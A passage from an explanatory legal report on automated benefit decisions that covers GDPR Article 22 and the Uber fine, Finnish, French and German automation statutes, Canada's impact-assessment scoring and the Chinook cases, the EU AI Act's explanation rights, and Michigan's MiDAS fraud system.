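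The AP has also fined the ride-hailing company Uber under Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints by 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The AP found that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed some accounts permanently when the ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this.

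CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the AP on the case, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process (*Automated decisions*, 2026). Uber disputes part of this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Uber has appealed, and courts don't always uphold large GDPR fines. PPC Land notes that a Rome tribunal annulled a 15 million euro penalty against OpenAI in 2026, and that a Luxembourg court sent Amazon's 746 million euro fine back to the regulator.

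The Uber decision offers little guidance on how much human involvement is enough, because the AP found none. Its treatment of temporary suspensions is more relevant to benefits. The regulators considered the suspensions significant because drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The same reasoning could apply to an agency that automatically stops someone's payments while it looks into a suspicious deposit, even if an official later restores the money.

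### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify several EU digital laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates the bill to 19 November 2025. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. The three exceptions would have stayed, but a decision could have counted as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

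The direct effect on benefit claimants would probably have been small. Under *SCHUFA*, the article is already a prohibition with exceptions, the contract exception hardly matters to a benefits office, and the words "decision" and "solely" would have remained, along with the argument about labels. The new wording still carried some risk, because the Court supported its broad reading with the article's protective purpose, and a future court might read a list of permitted decisions less generously for claimants than a right.

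EU member states negotiate such bills in the Council of the EU. Their first compromise draft of 20 February, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), reportedly dropped the rewrite of Article 22. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the removal of "several of the most dangerous changes" to EU privacy law, but still wanted the whole bill rejected.

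The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The governments will next negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site behind GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament does not appear to have voted on its own position yet. The rewrite of Article 22 could return in those negotiations, but the existing article remains in force for now.

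## Laws that require a rule written by people: Finland, France and Germany

Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR lets a national law authorise solely automated decisions if it also protects the people affected. Finland, France and Germany all let public bodies automate decisions within limits. Finland allows only rules that people wrote in advance, France bars software that revises its own rules unsupervised, and the main German provision excludes decisions that leave the authority a choice. None of the three laws mentions language models. An agency that wants to use one to decide whether 400 euros from a claimant's sister is income therefore has to work out whether wording meant for other software allows it.

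### What Finland lets a computer decide

Finnish agencies automated decisions for years before any statute dealt with the practice. The deputy parliamentary ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, who both oversee the legality of official action, found no proper legal basis for the automated procedures of the tax authority and the social insurance institution, according to a committee report of Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta.

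Finland's parliament passed two linked acts in March 2023, which took effect on 1 May. *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), published in Finland's official statute series, Suomen säädöskokoelma, added sections 53e to 53g to the Administrative Procedure Act. Under section 53e, an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already judged the parts that do. The decision must follow "processing rules" based on the applicable law and on advance consideration. The companion act, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), amended the Information Management Act, whose section 2(16) defines processing rules as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance to direct automated data processing.

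Some decisions are easy to make with rules written by people. The Legal Register Centre's *Decisions on the use of automation* lists conditions for automatically giving people more time to pay. For example, the applicant must have complied with any earlier payment decisions and sent only one such application that day. If any condition isn't met, an employee handles the application.

Open-textured terms such as "income" are harder to turn into a rule, but the Finnish rules don't exclude all of them. According to the government bill that the Eduskunta considered in 2022, an authority can identify recurring cases that share the same essential features and decide in advance how the law applies to them. For instance, it might decide that income above a certain amount always meets a statutory condition in a certain situation. An authority can also divide a decision between an official and software.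 In the bill's example, a tax official judges whether a taxpayer's explanation justifies a deduction and enters the assessment, and the software then completes the decision.

Before passing the law, the Finnish parliament changed the test for which matters an authority may automate. The government's version excluded matters that the authority had judged in advance to need case-by-case judgement. The final section 53e excludes matters that need such judgement, whatever the authority thought beforehand. This makes it easier for a claimant to argue that the authority was wrong to automate her type of case at all.

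### The Finnish record and the right to a human review

The two acts require an authority to keep much of what claimants in other countries had to go to court for:

| Provision | What the authority must do | How it could help a claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Procedure Act, s. 53g | State in the decision that it was automated, and where to find the decision to deploy the system | She knows that software decided |
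| Information Management Act, s. 28a | Document the rules well enough to show that they are lawful, including how the system avoids discrimination, hears people and gives reasons | She can compare the authority's reading of the law with her own |
| s. 28a | Be able to show for at least five years which rules decided a case and where a person took part | A reviewer can reconstruct the decision |
| s. 28c | Promptly correct errors that could affect decisions, and document them and their effects | She may find that others had the same problem |
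| ss. 28d and 28e | Adopt a reasoned decision to deploy the system and publish it online | She can see who approved the system and on what legal basis |

Section 28f also requires technical measures to keep the data current and correct. South Africa's government wanted to leave this to grant applicants.

Under section 53f, a person must be able to seek a free review of every part of an automated decision. The review is handled by the authority that made the decision or another under the same data controller. An authority need not offer a review if it grants what the person asked for and the request doesn't concern another party. Section 53e bars software from deciding the review, so someone has to look at the claimant's bank statement if she requests one. The guarantee covers only natural persons, so a company would have to rely on other law.

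Tax and customs are partly exempt. A separate law, applicable since January 2024, lets software decide some review requests if they need no case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do (Nordic Council of Ministers, 2024). This law allows more automation than the general one, but Parliament heard 27 expert opinions on it, compared with more than 60 on the general law.

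### Can a prompt be a processing rule?

Suppose a Finnish agency runs a language model with fixed parameters. Officials write a prompt telling the model to treat money as a loan if the recipient has to pay it back, and code then applies the income limit. No official sees the case before the agency sends the refusal.

This complies on a permissive reading. The prompt and the income limit are both literally rules that a natural person wrote in advance to direct automated data processing. The model doesn't learn from the cases it processes, and the agency can document the prompt and model version and keep both for five years.

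The strict reading focuses on the step left to the model, which is to infer from a name and an amount whether the sister wants her money back. Neither the prompt nor any other written rule determines how the model does this. If the answer depends on the circumstances of the transfer, it also seems to need the case-by-case judgement that section 53e reserves for officials.

The strict reading is much better supported. The bill that went to the Eduskunta explains that the requirement for processing rules excludes techniques based on probability instead of rules, which the bill calls learning AI techniques. Fixing a model after training stops it from learning, but its output of "income" or "loan" still depends on patterns it learned in training instead of rules that a person wrote. The Nordic Council of Ministers report also generally concludes that only rule-based systems can make fully automated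 decisions under the general law.

A narrower use might be lawful. If software only copies an amount from a scanned statement, the agency could argue that it is collecting data rather than making a decision, and that section 28f deals with the accuracy of that data. This argument seems reasonable for a figure that everyone would read the same way, but it doesn't cover the label on the transfer.

The words "natural person" may also limit how far agencies can use a model to draft their rules. An official who checks and approves every line may count as having drawn up the rule, but one who approves a thousand generated exceptions after a few sample tests probably does not.

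### France: rules that the authority controls and can explain

French law depends less on whether a decision needs judgement. Article 47 of the 1978 data protection act, as amended, lets an authority base an individual decision solely on an algorithm under certain conditions. Senators challenged the provision before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution. The Council upheld it in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018.

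In paragraph 69, the Council stressed that the law only allowed an authority to assess a person's situation using rules and criteria it had defined in advance. Paragraph 71 requires the authority to keep control of the processing and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing was applied to her. The Council concluded that a decision cannot be based solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and validation.

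In France, the decision letter must state that the authority used an algorithm, and article 47 makes a solely automated decision void if it doesn't. On request, the authority must provide the information listed in article R. 311-3-1-2 of the code on relations between the public and the administration. This covers how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, the data and their sources, the parameters and any weights as applied to the person, and the operations carried out. If the person makes an administrative appeal, the authority can't rely solely on the algorithm again. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* describes the French rules as a genuine "right to understand", and reports that French administrative case law doesn't let authorities use trade secrets to avoid it where individual rights are affected.

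On a permissive reading, a fixed model seems to pass the test about self-revision. It applies the same parameters to every bank statement, and a later version could go into use only after officials had tested and approved it. An agency would still have trouble with a model that a vendor hosts and updates at will, because the agency wouldn't control how the model's processing changes.

The strict reading relies on the Council's other requirements. The authority defined the income limit and the exclusion for loans, but not the criteria by which the model recognises a loan. The code also requires the authority to list the parameters applied to the claimant, which is hard because a language model has billions of them and none corresponds to "family loan". Rerunning her file with an altered payment reference would still help her, but a few such tests probably wouldn't amount to the detailed explanation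 the Council had in mind.

The strict reading seems stronger here too, although a fixed model complies with the best-known sentence of the decision. An agency might also fail on a simpler ground, because Article 47 prohibits solely automated decisions that process sensitive data, which a bank statement can easily reveal.

### Germany: no discretion, but plenty of interpretation

Germany's general rule, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG), has applied since January 2017. An authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of judgement (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

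Both terms have narrow legal meanings. An authority has discretion when the conditions of a rule are met and the law leaves it a choice about what to do, for example where it "may" revoke a permit. It has a margin of judgement when the courts partly defer to its view of whether a condition is met, as they do with examination marks. Most open-textured terms involve neither. German courts normally decide for themselves what such a term means and whether it applies, even when the question is as loose as whether a trader is "reliable" enough to run a business.

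This makes the permissive reading unusually strong. If a court would decide afresh whether the sister's money was a loan, the authority has no margin of judgement on that point, and section 35a doesn't stop a model from deciding it first. The strict reading relies on the section's apparent purpose of keeping people in charge of decisions that need evaluation. Applying a term like "reliable" requires evaluating the trader, even if a judge may later do so again, and most cases never reach a judge. That is a good argument for changing the wording, but the current wording favours the permissive reading. An agency would still need a separate provision permitting the automation, and the legislature could use that provision to exclude language models.

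The claimant's case would probably come under a different section. For most social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. It doesn't mention discretion or a margin of judgement, but it requires the authority to take account of relevant facts she supplies that the automatic process would otherwise miss. Section 24(1) VwVfG contains the same duty. If she writes on the form that her sister wants the money back in June, the agency can't ignore the note. The agency might want to use a language model to read such notes, and she would then have to argue about whether a model can take account of anything on the agency's behalf.

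German law gives people less to base a challenge on than Finnish law does. Section 28(2) VwVfG allows an authority to skip the usual hearing when it uses automatic equipment to issue decisions. Section 39(2) allows it to omit reasons for such decisions if the circumstances don't call for them. The GDPR's safeguards still apply to solely automated decisions about individuals, but these German exceptions show that a ban on automated discretion doesn't by itself make a decision contestable.

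In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli describes a hypothetical case, based on a real Dutch one, in which a restaurant owner applies for a pandemic bonus on a public platform. The platform applies fixed criteria that leave little if any room for discretion. It rejects her as ineligible without giving reasons, so she can't tell whether she failed to qualify or made a clerical mistake, and it doesn't let her correct or resubmit the form.

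The German act may soon change. In June 2026 the federal government reported that it aimed to put a bill amending the VwVfG before the cabinet in the last quarter of the year (Bundesregierung, 2026). Planned measures include treating some applications as complete or approved without an express decision. It is unclear whether the bill will also change section 35a.

### Adding an official

An agency that can't fully automate a decision can have a model draft it and an official sign it. The Finnish and German limits apply only to full automation, so they don't cover this arrangement if the official plays a real part in the decision. The bill before the Eduskunta expressly allows for software that drafts decisions. According to the bill, a merely formal approval isn't enough, and the official has to check the decision's content and correctness with the care that the constitution and the Administrative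 Procedure Act require. Finland's patent and registration office, PRH, says that in its assisted decisions the system prepares a draft, which an officer verifies and finalises before making the decision.

Under Finland's 2023 rules, a simple program that grants people more time to pay needs documented rules, a published deployment decision and five years of records. A language model that drafts benefit refusals needs none of these, provided an official properly reviews each draft, which is odd because its errors would be harder to find. General duties to investigate and give reasons still apply. The Nordic Council of Ministers report confirms that Finland had no legislation on decision-support systems when the report was written, and suggests that agencies could to some extent use machine learning to support decisions.

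French law deals better with decisions based partly on an algorithm, because its duty to disclose covers them as well as solely automated ones. A person can therefore ask how far the algorithm contributed. If a model had drafted her refusal, she would at least learn that it had.

### Discretion in the design

A more general objection to laws like these is that someone has to decide beforehand what the rule will be and which cases need no judgement. Ferrari Zumbini argues that officials increasingly exercise discretion in advance, by designing the system, and that this raises questions of legitimacy, accountability and democratic control. In Finland, an official must use discretion to decide that a type of case requires none, which the Nordic Council of Ministers report calls "meta-consideration".

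Suppose a Finnish agency adopts the rule that money from a relative is income unless the applicant uploads a signed loan agreement. The software then has nothing to interpret. But relatives seldom sign agreements when they lend each other money, so the officials who wrote the rule have in effect refused a large number of people without hearing from them. The South African bank check similarly used deposits in place of income. A law that demands exact rules may encourage such crude substitutes, because they are easier to automate than a fair test.

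Finnish law provides some protection against such a rule. The agency must show that its rules are lawful, and if family loans need individual judgement, section 53e forbids automating decisions about them. But the acts don't require the agency to consult claimants when it writes the rules. The information management board can examine an agency's documentation, but it isn't a judicial body and has little power to give binding orders. Parliament dropped some of the stronger powers the government had planned for it. The Nordic Council of Ministers report warns that doubtful decisions about which cases need judgement could become routine and go largely unsupervised.

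The objection is right about where the choice is made, but it doesn't show that people were better off before. Benefits offices have long given caseworkers manuals on what counts as income, and claimants seldom helped to write those either. A claimant can also still challenge the rule through her own case. The processing rules direct the software, but the official who reviews her refusal has to apply the law, so she can argue that the statute excludes loans even without a signed contract, and the official can agree.

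Using a language model doesn't avoid the objection either. Unlike a test that exists only in a model's behaviour, a written rule about loan agreements at least has an author and an approval date, and a journalist or lawyer can criticise it. A better way to address the problem with written rules is to open up the drafting process, as the Dutch Council of State began to do when it ordered ministers to publish the choices and assumptions in AERIUS.

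People who never ask for a review are the worst served by choices made in the system's design. If one claimant persuades an official that the rule about signed agreements misstates the law, section 28c requires the agency to correct the error promptly and document its effects. But the section leaves the correction of past decisions to other legislation, so it doesn't itself require the agency to reopen the cases of other people refused under the same rule.

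## Impact assessments: Canada's directive and the EU AI Act

In an impact assessment, a public body writes down the choices built into a decision system, and their risks, before it uses the system on anyone. Canada has required such assessments for federal decision systems since 2020 and scores each one. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, requires something similar, but benefits offices won't have to comply until December 2027.

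### Which Canadian systems need an assessment

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments, adopted the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and revised it in 2025. Before putting an automated decision system into use, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive binds about 97 institutions. It covers systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones they have significantly modified. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt, although it pays the country's main child benefit.

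The directive applies even when software only writes a summary for the official who makes the decision. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) covers one such tool, which produces a short report on an employer who wants to hire foreign workers, including details such as the wage offered and any compliance problems. Officers must still examine the underlying sources themselves and make every decision.

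Very simple rules can be exempt. The guide gives the example of a program that restricts a benefit to people aged 18 or over because the regulations clearly set that age limit, so the program doesn't replace anyone's judgement. But the directive covers rules that people developed using their judgement. It would probably have covered South Africa's bank check, since somebody had to decide that deposits could stand in for income.

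It is less clear whether Canada's directive would have covered BOSCO. The program was supposed to apply only the criteria in the Spanish regulations, so a Canadian department might well have considered it exempt. The exemption seems to rest on the assumption that the code matches the regulations, and an assessment could check whether it does.

Whether a hybrid system is exempt depends on its interpretation step. If the system uses a model to determine whether 400 euros from a claimant's sister is income, it clearly isn't exempt, even though the code that compares 1,700 euros with a limit of 1,500 might be exempt on its own.

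### How answers become a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score:

current score = raw impact score × 0.85

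If a department scores below the 80% threshold, which works out at 62 points, its current score equals its raw score. A department with 61 points therefore gets no deduction, while one with 62 gets the full deduction.

In a real assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada, a single mitigation point made an eight-point difference to the system's score. The assessment used an older questionnaire, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* set maximums of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. The system had a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37, just over 80% of the maximum, so its current score fell to 46. With 36 mitigation points, it would have stayed at 54. Both scores put the system at Level II, so the deduction did not change its level.

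Departments answer the questions themselves. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know an answer. That is cautious for the mitigation questions but seems incautious for the risk questions, because a department that has never checked whether its model is hard to explain could get a lower risk score than one that checked and found that it was.

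The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level, which sets the safeguards. The table uses the requirements in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft that preceded the 2025 revision.

| Level | Score | Explanation | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | Published account of how the system works in general | System may decide alone; people check its quality and can override it |
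| II, moderate | 26–50% | As Level I, plus an individual explanation with every refusal | As Level I |
| III, high | 51–75% | As Level II | A person reviews the system's output and makes the final decision |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | As Level II | As Level III |

The individual explanation must cover how the system reached its output, which factors mattered most and how officers used the result. This is probably the most useful sentence in the directive for the claimant with the sister, because the system produced the label "income". "1,700 exceeds 1,500" would therefore not be a full explanation.

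The recourse requirements are the same at every impact level. In the draft, departments must tell people how they can challenge the decision, and the options must be timely, effective and easy to use. The directive doesn't create an appeal where the law provides none.

### Scoring an invented benefit system

Suppose a Canadian department refuses a benefit to people above an income limit and is choosing between two designs. In one, a prompt contains the whole policy, and the model reads the bank statements and recommends a result. In the other, the model only labels each transfer, and code applies the limit.

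The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the current questions but not the points for each answer, so the figures in the two right-hand columns are invented, though the maximums are real.

| Area | Maximum | Policy in a prompt | Coded rules and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| System | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 12 | 9 |
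| Decision | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 31 | 31 |
| **Raw impact score** | 169 | 93 | 90 |
| **Mitigation score** | 77 | 58 | 63 |
| **Current score** | | 93 (55%) | 76.5 (45%) |
| **Level** | | III | II |

The coded rules lower the score in the algorithm area by three points, assuming the department no longer describes its process as "difficult to interpret or to explain". The reduction may be smaller, because the questionnaire has separate boxes for rules developed from law and policy and for patterns that a model found in data, and the department has to tick both for a hybrid system. Three points alone would also make little difference, since 90 points is 53% of the maximum and still Level III.

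The mitigation questions matter more here. One is whether the department links every key decision point in the system's logic to the relevant legislation, policy or procedure. Others are whether the audit trail shows the legal authority for the decision and captures information that helps to explain it. A department with coded rules can answer yes to these fairly easily. In the example, the five extra points take the department past the threshold of 62, so it deducts 13.5 points from its raw score.

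The rule layer moves the system from Level III to Level II, so the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. But the model still reads bank statements the same way. Someone whose loan it mislabels has lost the official most likely to notice the error, because of improvements to a part of the system that already worked correctly.

Under other assumptions, both designs would receive the same level, and a department with good records might pass the threshold without coded rules. The example shows only that the two designs can receive different levels, and that a rule layer can affect the level mainly through the mitigation score.

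Several of the questionnaire's questions do concern the interpretation step. They cover whether the system makes assessments that need judgement or discretion, whether its model is probabilistic, and whether it has to analyse unstructured data such as text files. They also cover whether the department checks the accuracy of the personal information used, whether the system takes into account everything the client provided, whether staff log when they override the system, and whether the audit trail identifies the version used for each decision.

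The questionnaire has no question about how often the model misreads a file. The 2024 draft requires departments to test for accuracy before launch, which should produce such a figure, but a department could give the same answers for a system with a 1% error rate as for one with a 10% error rate. Departments could also choose a convenient answer to the question about judgement. One may say that labelling a transfer needs judgement, while another may say that its model only extracts information and that any judgement is in the rules.

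### What departments have published

Nobody outside government can easily tell how many systems lack a required assessment. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published assessments in 2024, about five years after the directive took effect. In August of that year, World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of them covered immigration systems.

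In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI in federal institutions, covering more than 400 systems in 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Eighteen assessments for 400 systems isn't a compliance rate, because the register includes early research and tools that have nothing to do with decisions about individuals, and departments have published more assessments since 2024. The immigration department released one in August 2025 for facial recognition in the passport programme, and another that November for a model that streamlines applications to extend study permits (Government of Canada, *Open Government Portal*). There appears to be no recent official count of published assessments.

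In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa notes that the assessments are meant to be on the government's portal "and some are". She suggests that the register could link to those and indicate which other systems have been through the process. An applicant could then tell a missing assessment from one that the department never had to do.

Published assessments can also be confusing. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model used in managing employment insurance work give it 30 points and a Level I rating. Under the rules then in force, Level I required no peer review, notice to claimants or human involvement. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for another employment insurance system give it only 27 points but a Level II rating, presumably because the two versions of the questionnaire had different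 maximums. This second system picks out the claims where a recalculation is most likely to change someone's benefit. The 2024 draft requires a plain-language notice at every level, so a system like the first would now have to be announced.

### Chinook in the Federal Court

The best-known software in Canadian immigration cases is Chinook, an Excel-based tool that the immigration department built in 2018. It displays information from many visa applications in a spreadsheet and helps officers write notes recording their decisions. The department maintains that Chinook contains no AI and that an officer decides every case. Lawyers for refused applicants have argued that it encourages hasty decisions and standard phrases.

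The directive does not cover Chinook, which predates April 2020, unless the department has significantly modified it since then. The directive would probably cover a similar tool built today, because the Government of Canada's examples of systems in scope include those that summarize client information for officers.

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant refused a work permit challenged the use of Chinook. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, despite the department's position that the tool contains none. But he found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the court had to judge whether it was fair and reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. He wrote that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance", and dismissed the case.

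This resembles the Spanish government's argument that a claimant doesn't need BOSCO's code because a court can review the refusal itself. The argument is more convincing here, because Canadian visa applicants can obtain the officer's notes, whereas BOSCO's refusals came without reasons. But the notes are often very short. In *Patel v Canada* (2020), the Federal Court accepted that visa officers with heavy workloads can give brief reasons, but required those reasons to respond to the evidence.

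An applicant's best argument is therefore usually that the notes don't match the file. Suppose an officer refuses a student because she has "no family ties" at home, but her application lists a husband and two children there. A judge can set that refusal aside without finding out whether the family was missing from the spreadsheet or the officer overlooked them. The software matters when the notes are plausible but the officer never saw something that might have changed them. The applicant then has to show what was on the officer's screen, and *Haghshenas* gives a judge little reason to ask about it.

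### Does a breach of the directive help an applicant?

Suppose a department uses a system it never assessed to refuse someone, or sends her no explanation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is an internal policy, and Canadian courts don't generally enforce such policies as if they were statutes. The 2023 text provided for consequences under the Financial Administration Act, but these fall on institutions and officials and don't reverse a refusal. The 2024 draft dropped the section on consequences.

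She has two indirect arguments. One is legitimate expectations, the principle that a public body may have to follow a procedure it has clearly promised. In *Agraira v Canada* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada said the promise must be clear, unambiguous and unqualified. A published commitment to give every refused client a meaningful explanation might qualify. But the principle protects only procedure, so winning would usually get her an explanation or a new decision, which could be another refusal.

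The other argument is that the refusal was unreasonable. *Vavilov* already requires reasons that address the central issues a person raised, and judges can consider a department's published policies when they assess its reasoning. She could argue that the directive shows what the government itself considers an adequate explanation. This helps her if the reasons are already thin. If they are adequate, a missing assessment probably won't persuade a judge to set the decision aside.

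A published assessment may help her more than a missing one. If the department answered that its audit trail records the system version, every override and the officer responsible, she can ask for those records in her own case. If the department can't produce them, it has to explain why its published answer was wrong. The Federal Court does not appear to have overturned a refusal because of a breach of the directive, so both arguments remain largely untested.

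### Articles 27 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts the assessment and the individual's right to an explanation in separate articles. Both depend on whether the Act classes an AI system as high-risk. Annex III includes in that class systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits.

A rule layer also matters to the EU's definition of an AI system. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people, so BOSCO would probably fall outside the Act, though a hybrid system with a language model is covered. An agency might still argue that labelling transfers is a narrow procedural task or preparation for an official's assessment, either of which can exempt a system from the high-risk category. But the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and working out someone's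 income from her bank statements looks much like profiling.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems in Annex III. The assessment must describe:

- how the agency will use the system, for how long and how often
- who is likely to be affected, and the specific harms they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
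- what the agency will do if the harms occur, including how it handles complaints

The EU AI Act's assessment has no score or levels. The agency sends the results to a regulator and enters a summary in an EU database. It doesn't have to publish the full assessment, so a claimant may learn less from it than from a Canadian questionnaire.

Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It applies when an agency bases an individual decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. An official's signature can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't remove the right under Article 86. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't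 already provide the same right, so it matters most when an official was meaningfully involved in the decision. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights group, examined the two provisions together in a study of the remedies open to people affected by AI decisions.

The agency would have to tell the claimant with the sister that a model read her bank statement and classified the 400 euros as income. It would presumably also have to tell her that this classification put her over the limit. It is less clear whether the agency must explain why the model chose "income", because "main elements of the decision" is looser than the GDPR standard, under which the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied" to a person's data.

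The July 2026 amendment treats the two articles differently. It postponed the main sections of the Act's Chapter III, on high-risk systems, including Article 27. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, which include benefit systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the amendment did postpone Article 6, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. An agency could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed it if they had wanted to. The claimant's reading fits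 the text somewhat better, but the agency's is also plausible.

The EU AI Act's transitional rules generally exempt high-risk systems already in use until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An agency with an older system could therefore resist a person's request for an explanation even if Article 86 is in force.

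US federal guidance relies more on agencies to police themselves. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, complete an impact assessment before using them, monitor them and train the people who oversee them. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision should get human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to bring each high-impact system into compliance or stop using it, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't cover Nevada's unemployment appeals.

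### Using a system's assessment to dispute one refusal

An impact assessment evaluates a system, and the agency largely completes it before the disputed case exists. A Canadian impact score of 45% isn't evidence that the model labelled a particular transfer correctly. Even if a very good assessment included the model's error rate of 2%, a claimant couldn't tell from it whether her case was one of the errors, and a judge might take the figure as a reason to trust the label.

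Assessments help earlier in a dispute, when people are trying to find out what happened to them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that an immigration and refugee lawyer in Canada told researchers he uses published assessments to understand the systems that affect his clients' cases. Someone who knows that a model summarised her file can ask for the summary and compare it with what she sent. If she has a right of access to her personal data, she can also make a far more precise request.

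Most claimants don't have a lawyer who reads government questionnaires, so this help depends on the decision letter. The letter would connect the assessment to the decision if it linked to the assessment, quoted the label the model assigned and explained how to dispute it. Canada's 2024 draft comes close to this at Level II and above, where each refusal requires an individual explanation and a link to the general one. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* propose another connection through an article on complaints and legal protection, which accompanies articles on publication and expert audit.

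The assessment would also be more useful if it included test results for the interpretation step. A department could publish how often the model's labels differ from those officials give the same transfers without seeing the model's, and for which kinds of transfer. If most of the disagreements concerned money from relatives, the claimant whose sister sent her 400 euros could cite this in her appeal. That would give the reviewer a good reason to open the bank statement and phone the sister, though it wouldn't prove that the money was a loan.

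## Who answers for the error: contract disputes and suits against vendors

The claimant whose sister sent her 400 euros may not know how many organisations were involved in the decision to refuse her. An agency wrote the income policy, but one company may have turned it into code and another may supply the model that labelled the transfer. If the label is wrong, each can blame the others. American courts have dealt with disputes of this kind over unemployment benefits in Michigan, Medicaid in Tennessee, welfare processing in Indiana and teachers' jobs in Houston. None of these cases was about a language model's error, so they show who answers for a faulty rule or calculation but apply only by analogy when a model misreads a file.

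### Michigan's MiDAS and the rule about silence

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. Judge David Lawson describes how it worked in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 order in a suit against companies that helped to build it:

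1. When wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If she missed the deadline, MiDAS found that she had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information.
3. If she answered, certain multiple-choice options also led to a finding of fraud, even if she indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information.
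4. MiDAS demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If she didn't appeal or pay, the state intercepted her tax refunds and then garnished her wages.

The agency called these rules logic trees. They were completely explicit, but they didn't test for fraud. Deciding whether someone intentionally misled an agency requires weighing their explanation, which MiDAS could not do. The agency had replaced intent with things a computer could detect, such as a missed deadline or a ticked box.

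Another rule spread a person's earnings evenly across all 13 weeks of a quarter, including weeks when they hadn't worked. The dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 appeal ruling in the same dispute, gives the example of a woman who receives benefits in January, finds work and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $100 every week, so her January benefits would look improper. One real claimant's notice listed wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014, which might have made a reader question the figures.

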